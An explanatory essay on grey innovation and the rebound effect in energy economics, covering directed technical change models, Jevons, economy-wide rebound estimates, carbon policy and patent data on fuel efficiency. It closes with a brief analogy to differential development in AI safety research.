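# Grey innovation in energy: efficiency, carbon capture, batteries and rebound, and what they suggest for AI safety research

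## What clean, dirty and grey innovation mean

In environmental economics, a grey innovation makes a fossil-fuel technology pollute less per use but also encourages people to use it more. The standard example is a petrol engine that burns less fuel per kilometre. Each kilometre emits less carbon dioxide but also costs less, so people drive further or keep using petrol cars for longer. Total emissions may rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger. Clean innovation, such as a better electric car, draws drivers away from petrol, while dirty innovation, such as a cheaper way of building petrol cars, only adds to fuel use. The distinction matters to governments that fund research. A similar question has come up in artificial intelligence (AI), where research meant to make systems safer can also make them easier to release and use.

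### How markets steer research

Early economic models of climate change assumed that technology improves at its own pace whatever governments do. In those models, the main policy question is often how to get the price of carbon right, as Hémous (2024) explains in *Green Innovation*. The theory of directed technical change instead assumes that inventors choose what to work on, and that prices, policy and existing knowledge shape their choice. For example, innovation made air conditioners cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, and more efficient after oil prices rose.

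That illustration appears in the work that set the theory's standard form, by Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. Their model economy makes one final good, Y, from a clean input and a dirty input, roughly renewable and fossil energy:

Y = [Yc^((ε − 1)/ε) + Yd^((ε − 1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε − 1))

The number ε is the elasticity of substitution. If the clean input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the dirty one, buyers increase their ratio of clean to dirty input by about ε percent. When ε is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes. The paper treats this as the realistic case, since a successful clean technology does the same job as the fossil one.

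In every period each scientist decides which sector to work in. A success improves one machine by a fixed percentage and earns its inventor a patent that lasts a single period. The expected profit from clean research, divided by the expected profit from dirty research, is

(ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1 − α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

Here η is the chance of success, p the price of the input, L the number of workers in the sector, A the average quality its machines had already reached, and α the share of machines in the cost of production. The price term favours the backward sector, whose product is scarce and therefore expensive. The labour and quality terms favour the leading sector, because a sector with more workers is a larger market for a new machine, and a fixed percentage improvement is worth more on a machine that is already good.

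When clean and dirty inputs are substitutes, research pays more in the sector that is already more advanced. Solving for prices and employment reduces the last three terms to (Ac/Ad)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)), apart from a correction for the current period's advances. Suppose ε is 3, α is one third and clean machines are half as good as dirty ones. With equal chances of success, clean research then pays about 40 percent of what dirty research pays. Scientists therefore go to the dirty sector, which widens the gap and makes clean research pay even less relative to dirty research in the next period.

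Production of the dirty input degrades the environment, which recovers at a limited rate. If environmental quality reaches zero, it stays there, an outcome called an environmental disaster. Without any policy, the model always ends in disaster because dirty production grows without limit. A subsidy for clean research can change this outcome, and it can be temporary because scientists prefer clean machines without a subsidy once those machines are far enough ahead. Whether a temporary subsidy is enough depends on ε. If ε is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when α is one third, it averts disaster, provided the environment starts in good enough condition. If ε lies between 1 and that threshold, growth in the clean sector still increases dirty production, so averting disaster requires permanent policy. If ε is below 1, disaster can be averted only by ending growth. Delay is harmful even when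 a temporary subsidy would work, since every year of dirty research lengthens the time clean technology needs to catch up.

The optimal policy in the model combines a carbon tax with the research subsidy because the market fails in two ways. Firms that burn fossil fuel do not pay for the damage unless they are taxed. Scientists consider only one period's profit and gain nothing from later discoveries that build on theirs, so without a subsidy they neglect a clean sector whose value lies mostly in the future. A carbon tax could in principle correct both failures, since shrinking the dirty sector also makes dirty research less profitable. But as long as clean research needs support, a government using only a tax would generally have to set it higher than current damage justifies, which would reduce consumption more than necessary.

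### Why two categories are too few

This optimistic result depends on clean technology replacing dirty technology. Acemoglu and his co-authors also tried a variant with only one kind of machine, which researchers could make either more productive or less polluting. In this variant, subsidies for pollution-cutting research still prevent disaster, but the government has to pay them forever, and they slow long-run growth by taking researchers away from improving productivity. Making the old machine cleaner leaves it in use, whereas a substitute eventually outcompetes it.

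Even the variant leaves out the money an owner saves when a petrol engine needs less fuel, which can lead the owner to drive more. The variant's pollution-cutting device works like a filter. It saves the owner nothing, so nobody runs the machine more because of it.

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) builds that saving into a model of the car industry. Consumers in the model choose between a petrol car bundled with its fuel and an electric car bundled with its electricity. Making petrol cars cheaper to produce is dirty innovation, because people buy more of them and use more fuel. Making a petrol car go further on a litre is grey innovation. It lowers emissions per bundle but raises demand for petrol bundles, so total emissions could rise or fall. Any improvement to the price or efficiency of electric cars is clean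 innovation, because it moves buyers away from petrol.

A fuel-saving engine fits neither the clean nor the dirty category, because it saves energy but still runs on fossil fuel. Either label would hide part of its effect. Hémous lists clean versus dirty innovation and energy-saving versus energy-using innovation as separate strands of research, and the engine has a place in each. The effect of policy on grey innovation is also uncertain. In the car model, a higher fuel price encourages clean innovation and discourages dirty innovation, but it could move grey innovation in either direction, since petrol cars lose market share while every litre saved becomes worth more.

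A piece of accounting shows where the ambiguity sits. For any activity that runs on fossil fuel,

total emissions = service used × energy per unit of service × carbon per unit of energy

An energy service is what people want the energy for, such as kilometres driven or rooms heated. A petrol car's carbon dioxide emissions are the kilometres driven, multiplied by the litres of petrol used per kilometre and the carbon dioxide emitted per litre. Clean, dirty and grey inventions change different factors in this calculation.

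| Invention | Use of the fossil-fuelled service | Energy per unit of service | Carbon per unit of energy | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty: a cheaper petrol car | up | same | same | up |
| Grey: a more efficient petrol engine | up | down | same | up or down |
| Grey, in a wider sense: carbon capture, or gas in place of coal | up, if fossil energy becomes cheaper or more acceptable | varies | down | up or down |
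| Clean: a better electric car | down | same | same | down |

The last row leaves out the power plants that charge the electric car. The row above it uses "grey" more broadly than Aghion and colleagues, who apply it only to the fuel efficiency of cars, but the structure is the same because a single invention lowers one quantity and raises another.

The identity also gives a break-even point. If emissions per unit of service fall by a fraction f, total emissions rise only if use grows by more than f/(1 − f). Use must grow by 25 percent to cancel a 20 percent cut, double to cancel a 50 percent cut, and rise to ten times its original level to cancel a 90 percent cut. Small improvements are therefore much easier to undo than large ones. This growth is measured against what use would have been without the invention, which nobody can observe directly. Most disputes about whether a particular invention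 helps are about this comparison.

### Rebound

For efficiency improvements, economists have a standard way of estimating how much use will grow. Let e be efficiency, say kilometres per litre, and p the price of a litre. The fuel for one kilometre then costs p/e. Suppose demand has a constant elasticity n, so that a 1 percent fall in this cost raises the distance driven by about n percent. With k as a constant,

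service = k × (p/e)^(−n)

energy = service/e = k × p^(−n) × e^(n − 1)

Energy use therefore varies as e to the power (n − 1). The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that fails to appear. *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020) writes it as R = 1 − actual saving/potential saving. If efficiency rises by 1 percent, an engineer expects energy use to fall by about 1 percent, but it falls by about (1 − n) percent, so rebound is about n. *The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006) derives the same relation in terms of elasticities. When n is above 1, better efficiency raises energy use. This is called backfire or the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that it happens.

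A car that covers 10,000 kilometres a year at 10 litres per 100 kilometres burns 1,000 litres. A 25 percent rise in efficiency cuts this to 8 litres per 100 kilometres. If the owner drives the same distance, consumption falls by 20 percent, to 800 litres. With n = 0.2, the owner drives about 10,460 kilometres and burns about 837 litres, a saving of about 16 percent. Rebound is 18 percent, slightly less than n, because the rule that rebound equals n is exact only for small improvements and this one is large. With n = 1.3, the owner drives about 13,370 kilometres and burns about 1,069 litres, roughly 7 percent more than before the improvement.

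The first case is closer to ordinary driving in rich countries. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) finds that the more reliable estimates of short- and medium-run elasticity for petrol, driving and household electricity mostly fall between 0.05 and 0.4.

There are several reasons to treat n with caution. Fuel is only part of the cost of driving a kilometre. If it makes up a third of the full cost, and a 1 percent fall in the full cost would raise driving by 0.6 percent, then n is only 0.2. Efficient equipment also tends to cost more to buy, which holds back use. And people who expect to drive a lot have a good reason to buy an efficient car, so a simple comparison of owners can make heavy driving look like a result of efficiency when it was the reason for choosing the car. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell conclude that several studies may overstate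 rebound for reasons of this kind. They also point out that studies that measure driving in kilometres can understate rebound, because they miss owners who respond to a better engine by buying a heavier car.

The value of n is also not fixed for a given technology. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect rebound from better heating to shrink quickly once rooms pass about 22°C, because people want only so much warmth. Poorer households should show more rebound, since they are further from having all the heat they want. The extra warmth benefits them, and Gillingham and colleagues stress that rebound leaves society worse off only if the harm from added pollution outweighs such gains.

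So far the formula covers only direct rebound, the extra use of the service that became cheaper. Indirect rebound is the energy used by other things people buy with the money they save. A driver who spends the savings on a flight causes more of it than one who spends them on books. Economy-wide rebound adds up all the changes in energy use, including those by people who never bought the efficient product. For example, if American cars need less oil, the world price of oil falls and drivers elsewhere burn more. Gillingham and colleagues show that this price effect cannot cause backfire by itself, because the price falls only as long as total demand is lower than before. Claims of economy-wide backfire depend on another effect, in which cheaper energy services speed up economic growth, but there is little evidence for it.

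Labels for rebound effects vary between papers. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) divides total economy-wide rebound into only direct and indirect parts, while Dimitropoulos and Sorrell treat economy-wide effects as a separate category. Stern notes that total rebound can be negative. Supplying energy takes a lot of energy, so when households shift spending from energy to other goods, energy use may fall by more than engineers predicted.

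All of these are measures of energy. Gillingham and colleagues observe that rebound in emissions is often proportional to rebound in energy, but not when a policy changes the fuel, for example from coal to natural gas. For inventions that act on the carbon term of the identity, an estimate of energy rebound is therefore not enough to determine the change in emissions.

### Differential technological development

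Differential technological development is the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and many people who work on AI safety apply it to their own field. They want methods for making AI systems safe to advance faster than the systems' capabilities. They look to energy as a precedent because the strategy seems to have worked there. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg contrasts solar power with the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which drew on the budgets of a superpower in an arms race. Solar had long-running support while it was still uncompetitive, and the price of a module fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total shipped. But solar power is a substitute for fossil fuel, which makes it a clean innovation in the economists' sense. A safety technology instead modifies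 the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg's example is carbon capture at fossil-fuel power plants, which can be grey. Safety work on an AI system usually modifies that system too. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that anyone can reliably say in advance which technologies are protective. For example, a country that feels safe behind a shield against nuclear missiles may be readier to strike first, even though the shield looks purely defensive.

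## Steam engines, coal and rebound across whole economies

The idea that efficiency can raise energy use began as an argument about coal. In the 1860s many people in Britain expected engineers to make up for dwindling coal reserves by using coal more efficiently. A good steam engine did only about a sixth of the work its coal could in principle do, so there was plenty of room for improvement. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons replied that better engines and furnaces would empty the mines sooner. He was worried about scarcity, but his claim applies directly to emissions too.

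### Jevons and British coal

Jevons started from the fact that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal for every ton of iron, the trade becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron then falls and buyers want more of it. Eventually, he argued, the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. He conceded that this might not happen within every industry, but held that growth in one industry stimulates the others, so total coal use rises anyway. He left household coal out of the argument. If families gave up some of their fires, he thought, most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground.

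The steam engine was his main example. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that almost nobody could afford to run it. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." John Smeaton nearly doubled the efficiency of a later design and made it profitable, and James Watt more than doubled it again. With a bushel of coal, the average engine could raise 5.6 million pounds of water one foot in 1769 and 54 million in 1859, although in the second edition Jevons questioned whether the later figure referred to a heavier bushel. If it did, the gain was about sevenfold rather than nearly tenfold. Either way, greater efficiency lowered the cost of existing uses and made new ones worth paying for. Jevons expected steam ploughs and steamships to be next.

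Jevons's most striking figures come from Scottish ironmaking. The coal needed to make a ton of iron fell by more than two thirds, while the industry's total coal use rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown at least thirtyfold. He took this as proof that saving coal had increased its use. But the figures could also be explained if demand for iron would have soared anyway and the better furnaces kept coal use from rising even further.

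Under the constant-elasticity formula for rebound, a threefold gain in efficiency could cause a tenfold rise in coal use by itself only if each 1 percent fall in the coal cost of iron raised output by about 3 percent. Coal was only part of the cost of iron, so buyers would have had to respond even more strongly to the price of the iron. Such a response is far stronger than economists find for household energy. It is more plausible for a single region selling into a large market, because cheaper Scottish iron could displace iron made elsewhere. In that case, a decline in coal use elsewhere would have offset part of the growth in Scotland.

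Demand was also growing for other reasons. Jevons noted that the British population had about doubled since the start of the century, while coal use had risen more than eightfold. Britain also supplied much of the world with iron, and made about half of global output in 1870, according to Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency*. The authority Jevons quoted on the iron trade attributed its growth only "in some part" to the fuel-saving hot blast, which fed heated air into the furnace. The size of that part cannot be determined from the Scottish record, because there is no comparison case with the same railways, customers and population but the old furnaces.

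The same inference reappeared in 2010, when David Owen argued in *The New Yorker* that efficiency had driven up energy use for refrigeration and cooling. The average air-conditioned household used 37 percent more energy for cooling in 2005 than in 1993. *The "Rebound Effect"* (Rocky Mountain Institute, 2011) reports the economist James Barrett's reply. Income per person had risen by 30 percent, homes had become 16 percent larger and central air conditioning had doubled, while the average central unit in use had become only 11.5 percent more efficient. Barrett concluded that people would have used much more energy without the efficiency gains.

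Long historical comparisons have the same difficulty, although some suggest large rebound. Stern describes work by van Benthem, who found that developing countries use about as much energy per unit of income as rich countries did at the same income level, even though the products they buy are far more efficient. Higher demand for energy-intensive goods as people grow richer could have offset the savings, rather than a response to efficiency. Hart tried to separate the two effects with a model fitted to data from developed economies. He attributed a rebound of 50 percent to efficiency and the remaining gap to rising incomes.

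### Simulating an economy with and without the improvement

Economists mainly supply the missing comparison by simulating it with a computable general equilibrium model, a system of equations for an economy's producers, households and trade. The modeller first fits the equations to accounts of who buys what from whom, then raises the productivity of energy in some or all industries, often by 5 percent, and solves them again. Prices, wages, exports and the mix of industries all adjust. The difference in energy use between the two solutions is the actual saving, which the modeller uses to calculate the rebound.

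Much of the answer depends on how easily firms can substitute energy for other inputs. A simpler model by Saunders, which Stern sets out, makes this visible. Output comes from energy and a combination of capital and labour. With energy prices and the other inputs held fixed,

R = σ/(1 − S)

where S is energy's share of costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution between energy and the other inputs. When a unit of fuel does more work, fuel becomes a cheaper way of getting a job done, and firms shift towards methods that rely on it. This shift alone produces a rebound of σ. Output also grows, which adds the division by 1 − S. With energy at a tenth of costs, a σ of 0.25 gives a rebound of 28 percent, a σ of 0.7 gives 78 percent, and a σ of 1 gives 111 percent, which is backfire. Some research puts σ between 0.6 and 1. But Lemoine, who used industry estimates with a median of 0.25 in a more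 detailed model of the American economy, arrived at a rebound of 38 percent. The disagreement over σ is old, and it is enough to carry the result from modest rebound to backfire.

*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 studies that used general equilibrium models. The average long-run rebound was 58 percent and the median 55 percent, and 13 of the studies gave baseline estimates of about 50 percent or more. Efficiency improvements in homes and in industry produced rebounds of similar size. Brockway and colleagues searched for studies by keyword and did not attempt a systematic review or formally pool the results, so the average is a rough guide to the literature and has no margin of error.

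Rebound estimates also vary widely within individual studies. A model of Italy gave a baseline of 21 percent, but results ranged from 5 to 210 percent when its assumptions changed. A Spanish model ranged from 15 to 230 percent around a baseline of 87. In a British model, rebound for electricity was 21 percent if the supply of labour was fixed and 47 percent if more people would work at higher wages. Brockway and colleagues also report a result that recalls Jevons, in which the same 5 percent efficiency improvement across industry gave about 30 percent rebound for the United Kingdom and more than 130 percent for Scotland. This was mainly because Scotland exports a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so cheaper Scottish power attracted many more buyers. An efficiency gain can therefore increase energy use in one region while reducing it in the country as a whole.

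Two features of these models probably push the estimates up. Nearly all of them treat efficiency as free, although better equipment usually costs money. They also rely on assumed substitution elasticities, which the reviewers say have only a "tenuous link" to measured ones. A third feature works the other way, because the models improve only the productivity of energy. Real inventions often save labour and materials as well, which would raise output more and increase the rebound.

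In a Scandinavian model, making households more energy efficient reduced total energy use, with a rebound of about 40 percent, but raised carbon emissions. The electricity households saved was already low in carbon, so saving it avoided few emissions, and activity elsewhere in the economy added more than that.

Brockway and colleagues then looked at 12 studies that used other methods, whose estimates averaged 71 percent. They gave particular weight to work by Barker and colleagues, who modelled the world economy with and without a set of efficiency policies recommended by the International Energy Agency. Barker's team included the policies' costs and found a rebound of about 50 percent by 2030, most of it from higher output. Some of the other results are hard to take at face value. Estimates in one study of 40 countries ranged from −2,716 percent for Brazil to 636 percent for Indonesia. An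 earlier team led by Brockway used two methods, which gave estimates of 13 and 40 percent for American rebound and 208 and 77 percent for Chinese rebound.

These numbers matter for climate planning because most scenarios that meet the Paris targets rely on efficiency to hold down energy demand. Global final energy use grew by an average of 1.8 percent a year between 1971 and 2018, but on average it does not grow in the scenarios for 1.5°C of warming that Brockway and colleagues took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Brockway and colleagues found that the models behind such scenarios include only some of the ways rebound occurs, and that the models' documentation hardly mentions it. If half of the expected savings fail to appear, low-carbon supply and carbon capture have to make up the difference.

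### Inferring efficiency from the data

Simulations depend on elasticities that someone has to choose. A newer group of studies tries to avoid this by estimating rebound directly from historical data on energy use. They use a structural vector autoregression, which forecasts several series at once, usually energy use, economic output and the price of energy, each from its own past and the past of the others. An unexpected fall in energy use might reflect a recession, a jump in prices or something else, so the researchers separate the forecast errors into independent underlying shocks. They interpret the part of a fall in energy use that output, prices and past values don't explain as an efficiency gain.

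They then follow energy use over the months after such a shock. If e₀ is the initial change in energy use and eᵢ the change that remains after i months, rebound is

Rᵢ = 1 − eᵢ/e₀

If energy use drops by 1 percent at first and is still 0.25 percent lower a year later, rebound after a year is 75 percent. If the reduction has vanished after four years, rebound is 100 percent. Output and prices can change in the meantime, so the measure should include every channel in the economy, but it does not show how much each contributed.

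Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2021) applied this method to American data from 1973 to 2016. They separated the shocks with independent component analysis, a machine-learning technique that looks for a set of shocks that are as unrelated to one another as possible. They estimated that rebound reached about 100 percent after four years. An efficiency gain ought to raise output and lower energy prices, which would spread the rebound. In the earlier working-paper version, as Stern describes it, both responses went in the expected direction but were too uncertain to distinguish from zero in most periods, leaving no clear evidence of how the saving was lost.

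Unmeasured causes might explain some of that result. Berner and colleagues (2022) therefore added data on exchange rates, unemployment, industrial production and producer prices, and extended the analysis to France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Their rebound estimates ranged from 78 to 101 percent, according to the summary in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*. The five countries' results are similar, but they could share the same errors because the method is nearly the same in each case.

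*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (December 2025) examines whether rebound changes over time. Marcio Santetti used American data from the end of 1976 to the end of 2024 and allowed the relationships between the series to vary. He estimated rebound at six peaks and six troughs of the business cycle. At the peaks, the median rebound estimates from monthly data were 76 to 87 percent after one year and 97 to 100 percent after three. Those from quarterly data were 69 to 76 percent after one year and 94 to 99 percent after three. The estimates for the troughs were similar.

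Santetti reports backfire in the 1990s, but the evidence for it is weak. For the peak of July 1990, the median rebound after three years was 100.2 percent, with 80 percent of the estimated distribution between 96.5 and 104.2 percent, so the result is indistinguishable from a rebound of exactly 100 percent. For the peak of February 2020, the corresponding range was 87 to 100.5 percent, which is consistent with a modest lasting saving.

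A more basic reason to doubt the figure of 100 percent is that Santetti removed the long-run trend from energy use before estimating the model. A lasting efficiency gain would lower that trend, so removing it can also remove the saving he was looking for. The remaining departures from the trend tend to fade, and under this method their fading counts as rebound. Bruns, Moneta and Stern did not depend on this step in the same way, since they modelled the level of energy use.

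Another problem is that the shock may not be an efficiency gain. Santetti's main model includes economic activity, energy use and the price of crude oil, but not the weather. An unusually mild winter would reduce energy use for a few months without a matching change in the other two series. When normal weather returned, the model would show an efficiency gain followed by complete rebound. Stern, a co-author of both earlier studies, acknowledges that it is easy to question whether this approach has identified efficiency improvements at all. He thinks the most credible estimate so far is probably the 102 percent rebound that a calibrated model by Rausch and Schwerin gave for the United States between 1960 and 2011, but that model has a similar weakness. In it, firms buy more efficient equipment when equipment becomes cheaper or energy becomes more expensive, and the efficiency gains that come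 from cheaper equipment always raise energy use, whatever numbers the modeller chooses.

### The case against large rebound

Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner start from the small responses that researchers measure among drivers and households, and estimate how much the rest of the economy could add. According to Stern, they estimate that the fall in energy prices adds a rebound of 20 to 30 percent. They expect cheaper energy to have little effect on growth, because they think consumers and firms have limited scope to shift towards energy-intensive goods and methods. In an earlier comment in *Nature*, they and Matthew Kotchen called claims of backfire a distraction and put economy-wide rebound at no more than 60 percent.

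The Rocky Mountain Institute, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, made a similar case in 2011. It was responding to the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian organisation whose literature review had concluded that rebound could erode much, and sometimes all, of the expected saving. Jonathan Koomey, a senior fellow at the Rocky Mountain Institute, estimated direct rebound at zero or very little for most devices and 10 to 30 percent for heating and cars. He put the effect of respending the savings at no more than 6 to 8 percent, because energy makes up about that share of the economy. He said he had not yet worked out what to make of the remaining effect, in which firms substitute energy for other inputs, and asked those who believed it was large to demonstrate it.

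That request was fair, since the evidence on substitution was poor then and still is. But the two sides differ most on what was omitted. A cap of 6 to 8 percent on respending is a reasonable approximation for a household that buys a better refrigerator. It does not cover a steelworks that expands because its energy costs have fallen, or a new industry that becomes profitable for the same reason.

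The institute's own historical evidence has the same flaw as Jevons's figures. Its chief scientist, Amory Lovins, pointed out that American oil use fell by 17 percent between 1977 and 1985 while the economy grew by 27 percent. Oil was very expensive for much of that period. By the measure in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, its average real price between the peaks of 1980 and 1981 was about three times the 1990s average. High prices push people towards efficient equipment and discourage them from using it more, so the episode is weak evidence of what efficiency would do when energy is cheap.

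### Why the estimates can differ without contradicting each other

A small direct rebound is compatible with a large economy-wide one because the economy-wide rebound includes the direct rebound and several other effects. For example, a direct rebound of 20 percent, a price effect of 25 percent and a respending effect of 7 percent are all within the ranges that the sceptics give. These add up to 52 percent, or 44 percent if each effect reduces only the saving that remains after the others. Both figures are close to the average of the simulation studies, before counting any effect on economic growth.

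The methods also hold different things fixed, and they mean different things by an efficiency gain.

| Approach | What counts as an efficiency gain | What it leaves out or assumes | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of drivers and households | A cheaper energy service, often inferred from changes in fuel prices | Leaves out effects on other people, firms and prices | About 5 to 40 percent |
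| General equilibrium models | A rise in the productivity of energy, usually at no cost | Assumes how easily firms and consumers substitute | Average 58 percent, with a very wide range |
| Vector autoregressions | An unexplained fall in energy use | Assumes that the fall came from efficiency | About 78 to 101 percent |

The two camps are closer than they sound. The ceiling of 60 percent in *Nature* came from Barker and colleagues, whose global estimate Brockway's team singled out as especially informative. Both camps accept that about half of the expected saving could disappear. That can be both a reason to stop worrying about backfire, as one camp says, and a serious gap in climate scenarios, as the other says.

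The best-supported estimate of rebound across a whole economy is around 50 percent, with a lot of uncertainty on either side. The estimates near 100 percent deserve less weight until someone can show that the shocks behind them are improvements in efficiency. Backfire is most plausible in energy-intensive industries, in the energy sector itself and where exports can expand easily, because models tend to find larger rebound there. A Norwegian model, for example, gave more than 100 percent for metals but only modest rebound for fisheries and road transport. Jevons's examples were iron and steam power in Britain, which exported worldwide and was still finding new uses for engines. He may have been right about them, but they are a poor guide to rebound from products such as refrigerators.

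### Welfare, carbon prices and caps

People use more of a service when it gets cheaper because they value it, so rebound brings a benefit, though people in climate debates usually treat it as a loss. Jevons thought that using coal more efficiently increased wealth and supported a larger population, and he regretted only that it would exhaust the coal sooner. The Rocky Mountain Institute likewise describes the growth that efficiency produces as a bonus. A heating example shows how to weigh the extra benefit against the extra pollution.

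Suppose a household spends $1,000 a year on gas for heating, and a new boiler can provide the same warmth for $800. The household chooses 5 percent more warmth and pays $840. It has given up $40 of an expected $200 saving, a rebound of 20 percent. The extra warmth would have cost $50 with the old boiler, more than the household was willing to pay, and now costs $40, so it is worth something in between, say $45. Leaving aside the price of the boiler, the household saves $160 and gains about $45 worth of warmth. That makes it about $205 better off, compared with $200 if it had kept the same temperature.

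Suppose every dollar's worth of gas causes 20 cents of climate damage that nobody pays for. The extra gas causes $8 of damage and brings the household a net benefit of $5, so the rebound costs society $3. The boiler still produces a total gain of $237, with $205 going to the household and $32 coming from avoided damage. Without rebound, the gain would have been $240. Rebound therefore removes a fifth of the emission cut but only about 1 percent of the total benefit. If the damage were less than 12.5 cents per dollar of gas, the rebound itself would be a net gain.

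A carbon price makes the household take the damage into account. With a tax of 20 cents on each dollar of gas, the household turns up the heating only if the extra warmth is worth more than the fuel and the damage together. Some rebound may remain, but it is no longer a concern because the polluter pays for the damage.

A government that wants to cancel rebound altogether can set the tax higher. If efficiency rises by 25 percent and a tax raises the fuel price by 25 percent, the service costs the same as before. People then have no reason to use more of it, and energy use falls by the full 20 percent. Cancelling economy-wide effects takes a higher tax. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* summarises a model of Austrian households by Kulmer and Seebauer, in which a 10 percent gain in the efficiency of fossil-fuel use led to a total rebound of 65 percent. Direct rebound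 made up only 8 to 12 percentage points of this, and cancelling the total rebound required a tax of 43 percent.

A binding cap works differently because it fixes the total. If a government issues a set number of emission permits and firms use all of them, a more efficient machine cannot raise or lower emissions under the cap, however large its rebound. When one firm needs fewer permits, their price falls and another firm buys them. Efficiency still makes the cap cheaper to meet, which may persuade the government to tighten it. But the cap only limits emissions inside the scheme, so if lower fuel demand there reduces the world price of oil, people in countries without a cap can burn more.

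An efficiency standard offers no such protection, because it limits energy per unit of service but not the amount of service people use. Stern describes an analysis by Fullerton and Ta of what happens when a standard already applies and someone invents a cheaper way to meet it. Manufacturers would have met the standard anyway, so the invention saves no energy directly. But it makes the service cheaper, so people use more of it, and even a small increase causes backfire. In Fullerton and Ta's model, tightening a costly standard leaves consumers with less money to spend, so energy use falls by more than the standard requires.

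## Patents that make combustion engines more efficient

Rebound studies start with a more efficient machine and estimate how much more people use it. But a firm first has to decide to work on efficiency rather than on cheaper petrol cars or electric ones, and its patents record that choice. Aghion and colleagues, whose model of the car industry separates clean, dirty and grey innovation, used car patents to test how fuel prices, public money and a firm's own past influence that decision.

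### Why dearer fuel can push grey research either way

In the model, each variety of car has a single maker, which spends money on research before it starts production. Buyers care about the combined cost of the car and its fuel. For a petrol car, leaving out the maker's profit margin, that cost is

cost = 1/A + p/e

where A is the number of cars the firm gets from one unit of labour and other inputs, p is the price of fuel and e is the car's fuel efficiency. Dirty innovation raises A and grey innovation raises e.

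The reward for a small improvement is roughly the money it saves per car multiplied by the number of cars sold. Higher fuel prices reduce car sales, which lowers the reward for both dirty and grey research, but they increase the saving per car only for grey research.

Suppose fuel makes up 30 percent of the combined cost and its price rises by 10 percent. The combined cost rises by 3 percent, while a given gain in efficiency is worth 10 percent more per car. If sales of petrol cars fall by 6 percent, the reward for grey research rises by about 3 percent. If buyers are more sensitive to cost and sales fall by 15 percent, the reward drops by more than 6 percent. The reward for dirty research falls in both cases. Higher fuel prices are therefore more likely to discourage grey research when buyers react strongly to the price of cars and when electric cars are a close substitute.

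Petrol cars also compete with one another. When fuel prices rise, the most efficient models lose the least and can take customers from less efficient ones. The makers of the efficient models may then do more of both kinds of research on petrol cars, even as other firms cut back.

### Sorting patents by their codes

Aghion and colleagues took their patents from a worldwide database run by the European Patent Office. They used only triadic patents, which cover inventions protected in Europe, Japan and the United States. Protection in all three places is expensive, so this restriction removes most inventions of little value. It left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents filed between 1978 and 2005. In the 1980s firms filed about one clean patent for every ten dirty ones, and by 2005 they filed about six for every ten.

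Every patent carries International Patent Classification codes that describe its technology. Aghion and colleagues classified codes for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and codes for the internal combustion engine as dirty. They called dirty patents grey if their codes related to fuel efficiency. The grey codes cover fuel injection, electronic control of the fuel supply, devices that stop fuel flowing at idle, and ways of adding air or other substances to the mixture.

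A typical grey patent protects a method for controlling fuel injection so that the engine wastes less fuel. One purely dirty patent protects a 12-cylinder engine. Cars with such engines get about 15 miles per gallon, while the average new American car got 33.8 in 2011.

The codes are only a rough guide to what an invention does in practice. They identify patents on fuel injection, but a car maker can use better injection to make a car more powerful or heavier instead of more economical. The codes also don't cover how much people drive or how many petrol cars they buy, so they cannot show the extra demand that is part of the model's definition of grey.

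Measuring the fuel price each firm faces is also difficult. Oil has a world price, so fuel prices differ between countries mainly because of taxes. A firm that expects to sell mostly in the United States should care more about American taxes than German ones. Aghion and colleagues inferred each firm's markets from the countries where it had taken out patents between 1965 and 1985. If a firm had two thirds of its patents in the United States and one third in Germany, they weighted the two countries' fuel prices in that proportion, before adjusting for the size of each economy. They examined patenting by 3,412 firms and individuals from 1986 to 2005. Because each firm has its own mix of markets, they could compare firms within the same year, which removes the effect of shocks that affected all firms. Popp's 2002 study of American patents could not make this comparison because it used national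 totals.

### What fuel prices and public money did

The main estimates count grey patents as dirty. In these estimates, a 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones a year later. Aghion and colleagues then estimated the responses of grey and purely dirty patents separately. The figures below are elasticities, so 0.5 means a 10 percent increase in the item on the left is associated with about 5 percent more patents. Standard errors are in brackets.

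| | Clean patents | Grey patents | Purely dirty patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | 0.848 (0.461) | 0.282 (0.398) | −0.832 (0.214) |
| Public research spending | 0.031 (0.047) | 0.081 (0.034) | −0.020 (0.030) |
| Firm's past clean patents | 0.379 (0.090) | −0.005 (0.035) | 0.047 (0.035) |
| Firm's past grey patents | 0.185 (0.106) | 0.418 (0.035) | −0.141 (0.025) |
| Firm's past purely dirty patents | −0.011 (0.066) | 0.192 (0.038) | 0.544 (0.026) |

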